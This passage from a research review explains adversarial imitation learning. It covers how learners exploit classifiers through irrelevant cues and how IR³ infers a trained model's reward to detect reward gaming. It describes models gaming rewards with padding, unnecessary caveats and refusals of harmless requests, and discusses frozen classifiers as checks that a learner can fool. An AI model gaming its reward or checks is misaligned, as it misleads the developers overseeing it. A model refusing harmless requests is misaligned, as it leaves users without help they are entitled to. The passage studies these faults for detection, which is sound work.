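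*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar remedy to the method of Ye and colleagues. It keeps some comparisons with older answers in the classifier's training data, while the learner still updates on new answers. Its analysis shows that the reward depends on which learner answers the classifier trains against, so the number of old answers kept also changes the reward. Keeping many can push the learner to overcorrect its old faults.

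### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

In the cases so far, the learner exploits a weakness in the classifier, but the classifier can also tell expert from learner by a difference that has no bearing on the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this gets worse as the learner improves. An unskilled robot is easy to recognize because it drops things. Once the robot stops dropping things, the classifier can only stay accurate by using whatever differences remain, such as the lighting.

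If the learner can control the cue, as with the length of an answer, it may change the cue instead of improving its work. When the cue is outside its control, like the brightness of the room, its good and bad attempts score equally badly and it stops learning. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that the learner may settle into behaviour that has no meaning for the task.

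Żołna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated robot arms that learned from images and 100 human demonstrations per task. A robot trained with GAIL could learn to lift a block but failed when two extra blocks lay nearby, although the experts looked no different. The classifier had apparently learned where the extra blocks lay in the recordings. In another test, they changed the gripper's colour in the demonstrations, and performance dropped even for the stronger version of GAIL they had built for comparison.

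One remedy is to show the classifier pairs of images that differ only in irrelevant ways, and to reverse its training whenever it tells those pairs apart better than chance. Images from the first moments of each attempt work well because neither the expert nor the robot has done anything yet, and nobody has to list the irrelevant cues. The other remedy is to cut an attempt short when the classifier's score has stayed above its median for ten steps. This keeps successful endings rare in the robot's data, so the classifier continues to associate them with experts. With both remedies, the robots reached expert level on all four of the main tasks, and the changed gripper no longer mattered.

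Xu and Denil trace the fault to the labels. GAIL labels all of the learner's outputs as negative examples, including the good ones, so a classifier that recognizes good work has to unlearn it as the learner improves. They treat the learner's outputs as *unlabelled* instead, a mixture in which some share η are successes. The classifier's average loss on the failures can then be estimated without knowing which outputs they are:

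$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{learner}} - \eta\,L_{\text{experts}}.$$

Each $L$ is the average loss from labelling that group's outputs as failures. The formula takes the loss for the whole mixture and subtracts the part due to the successes, on the assumption that successes look like expert work.

A classifier that relies on an irrelevant cue makes this estimate negative, which is impossible for a real loss. Suppose η is 0.5 and the classifier gives every expert output a D of 0.99 and every learner output a D near 0. Labelling the learner's outputs as failures gives a loss near 0, while labelling an expert's output as a failure gives a loss of −log 0.01, or 4.6. The estimate is therefore 0 − 0.5 × 4.6 = −2.3. The training program treats a negative estimate as a sign of overfitting and adjusts the classifier to counter it.

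This made little difference on a simple walking task, where every version came close to the expert. On lifting, the new method came close to the expert and clearly beat GAIL. On stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance. In a test more relevant to using a classifier as a check, Xu and Denil kept some expert demonstrations out of both classifiers' training data. As the learner improved, GAIL's classifier labelled more and more of these held-out demonstrations as failures, while still accepting the ones it had trained on. The new classifier continued to accept both sets.

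The weak point is that setting η means assuming how often the learner succeeds, which is one of the things a developer would hope to learn from the classifier. Xu and Denil chose η by trial and error, and 0.5 worked best for lifting. A value too low made the classifier label everything a failure, and one too high made it label everything a success. η should also rise during training, but they kept it fixed.

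The same confusion between source and quality appears in text. In a separate experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted PARED's classifier to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. On new prompts, its AUC was 0.83 for adult answers and 0.91 for child answers. They then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt and compared the classifier's highest-scoring answer with another chosen at random. The highest-scoring answer won only 58% of the decided comparisons overall. It won 54% for adults, which is within the margin of error of 50%, and 63% for children.

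Part of the explanation may be that the 16 answers were much alike, so choosing well could gain little. The classifier had also learned to tell two models apart, while this test required it to rank answers from a single model. In a control test, the researchers generated both sets of answers with GPT-5.1, one with the instructions that defined the expert and one without. AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.676, so much of the original accuracy probably came from recognizing which model had written the answer.

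One precaution, which Wiliński and colleagues credit to Sun and van der Schaar, is to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell its outputs from those of the same model before fine-tuning. The two sets of outputs have most features in common, so the classifier has fewer irrelevant differences to rely on. The drawback is that the classifier learns to recognize imitations of the experts' work instead of the work itself.

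### A fixed standard or a moving one

These remedies create a dilemma for anyone who wants to use the classifier both to train a system and to check the finished result. A frozen classifier applies the same standard to every output, so its scores for two systems are comparable even a year apart. But a learner that trains on those scores can game them. For example, the PARED model that outscored the expert in 92% of pairs had the lowest win rate in the table.

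A refitted classifier resists gaming because its standard keeps changing, but for the same reason its scores can't certify that an answer is valid. Answer C, which leaves out a step, scored 0.09 when the classifier was fitted against a poorly trained learner and 0.83 when it was fitted against one that almost always wrote answer A. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that RARO's critic may favor vastly different answers at different points in training. Although the critic writes out its reasoning, Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from it.

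Using the last version of a refitted classifier doesn't help either. By the end of training, PARED's classifier had an AUC of about 0.54, so it could barely distinguish the learner's answers from the expert's. But a different measure of the distance between them, calculated from the same eight features, had tripled since the start of the run. The low AUC therefore didn't show successful imitation, because the learner's answers had moved away from the expert's in ways that this kind of classifier didn't detect.

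A developer can train the learner with a refitted classifier and use a separate, frozen one only for checking. The learner then gets no direct reward for exploiting the frozen classifier's errors. This protection weakens if the developer repeatedly uses the frozen classifier's scores to choose which version of the model to keep, since that also selects for outputs the classifier overrates. The frozen classifier may also miss faults that appeared only later, because it was trained to distinguish experts from an earlier learner.

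A frozen classifier can still help detect gaming. If it begins to score the learner above experts on new prompts, something other than imitation is raising the score, so Wiliński and colleagues treat an AUC below 0.5 as a warning. The test needs only some unused demonstrations, and nobody has to judge quality. It would be particularly useful where there are no known answers to reveal R-AIRL's decoupling, in which reward rises but accuracy doesn't. But it can miss a learner that has replaced good work with tricks and doesn't yet score above the experts.

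### Using IRL to find gaming

IRL can also be applied to a trained model to infer what its training rewarded. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It treats the trained model as the expert and compares its samples with samples from the same model before that training. The method doesn't need access to the original reward.

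A neural network receives five answers to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. It gives each answer a score $R$, and the probability that it picks answer $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The best possible score is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made the answer, plus a constant for each prompt. For example, if 60% of the trained model's answers contain a needless warning, up from 10% before training, then ignoring the constant, answers with the warning score ln 6, or 1.79. Answers without it score ln(0.4/0.9), or −0.81.

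Beigi and colleagues tested this on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The inferred reward covers everything that training encouraged, good and bad. To separate the good from the bad, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. The score then becomes a sum of contributions from these features. The researchers collect answers already known to be gamed and flag each feature whose contribution to those answers' scores is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

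For a model that had learned to write too much, this method flagged 22 features in four groups: needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. Their total contribution detected gamed answers well.

| Kind of gaming | AUC of the original reward | AUC of a simple rule | AUC of the flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test with a known true reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
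| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

AUC here is the probability that the detector ranks a gamed answer above an honest one. The simple rule, such as measuring length, came closest on the kind of gaming it was designed for.

Further training that penalized the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the artificial test, the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. These results come mainly from Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

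When used as a detector, this method largely avoids the dilemma between frozen and refitted classifiers. The inferred reward can stay fixed because the model being examined has finished training and could not have adapted to it. That changes once a developer trains the model to avoid the flagged features, since the model can then learn to game in ways those features don't capture.

The method also depends on knowing what kinds of gaming to look for. Beigi and colleagues estimate that it needs about 100 to 500 examples of gamed answers, and they accept that this limits its use against kinds nobody has anticipated. Behaviour alone shows what training encouraged, but people still have to identify which of that behaviour they didn't want.
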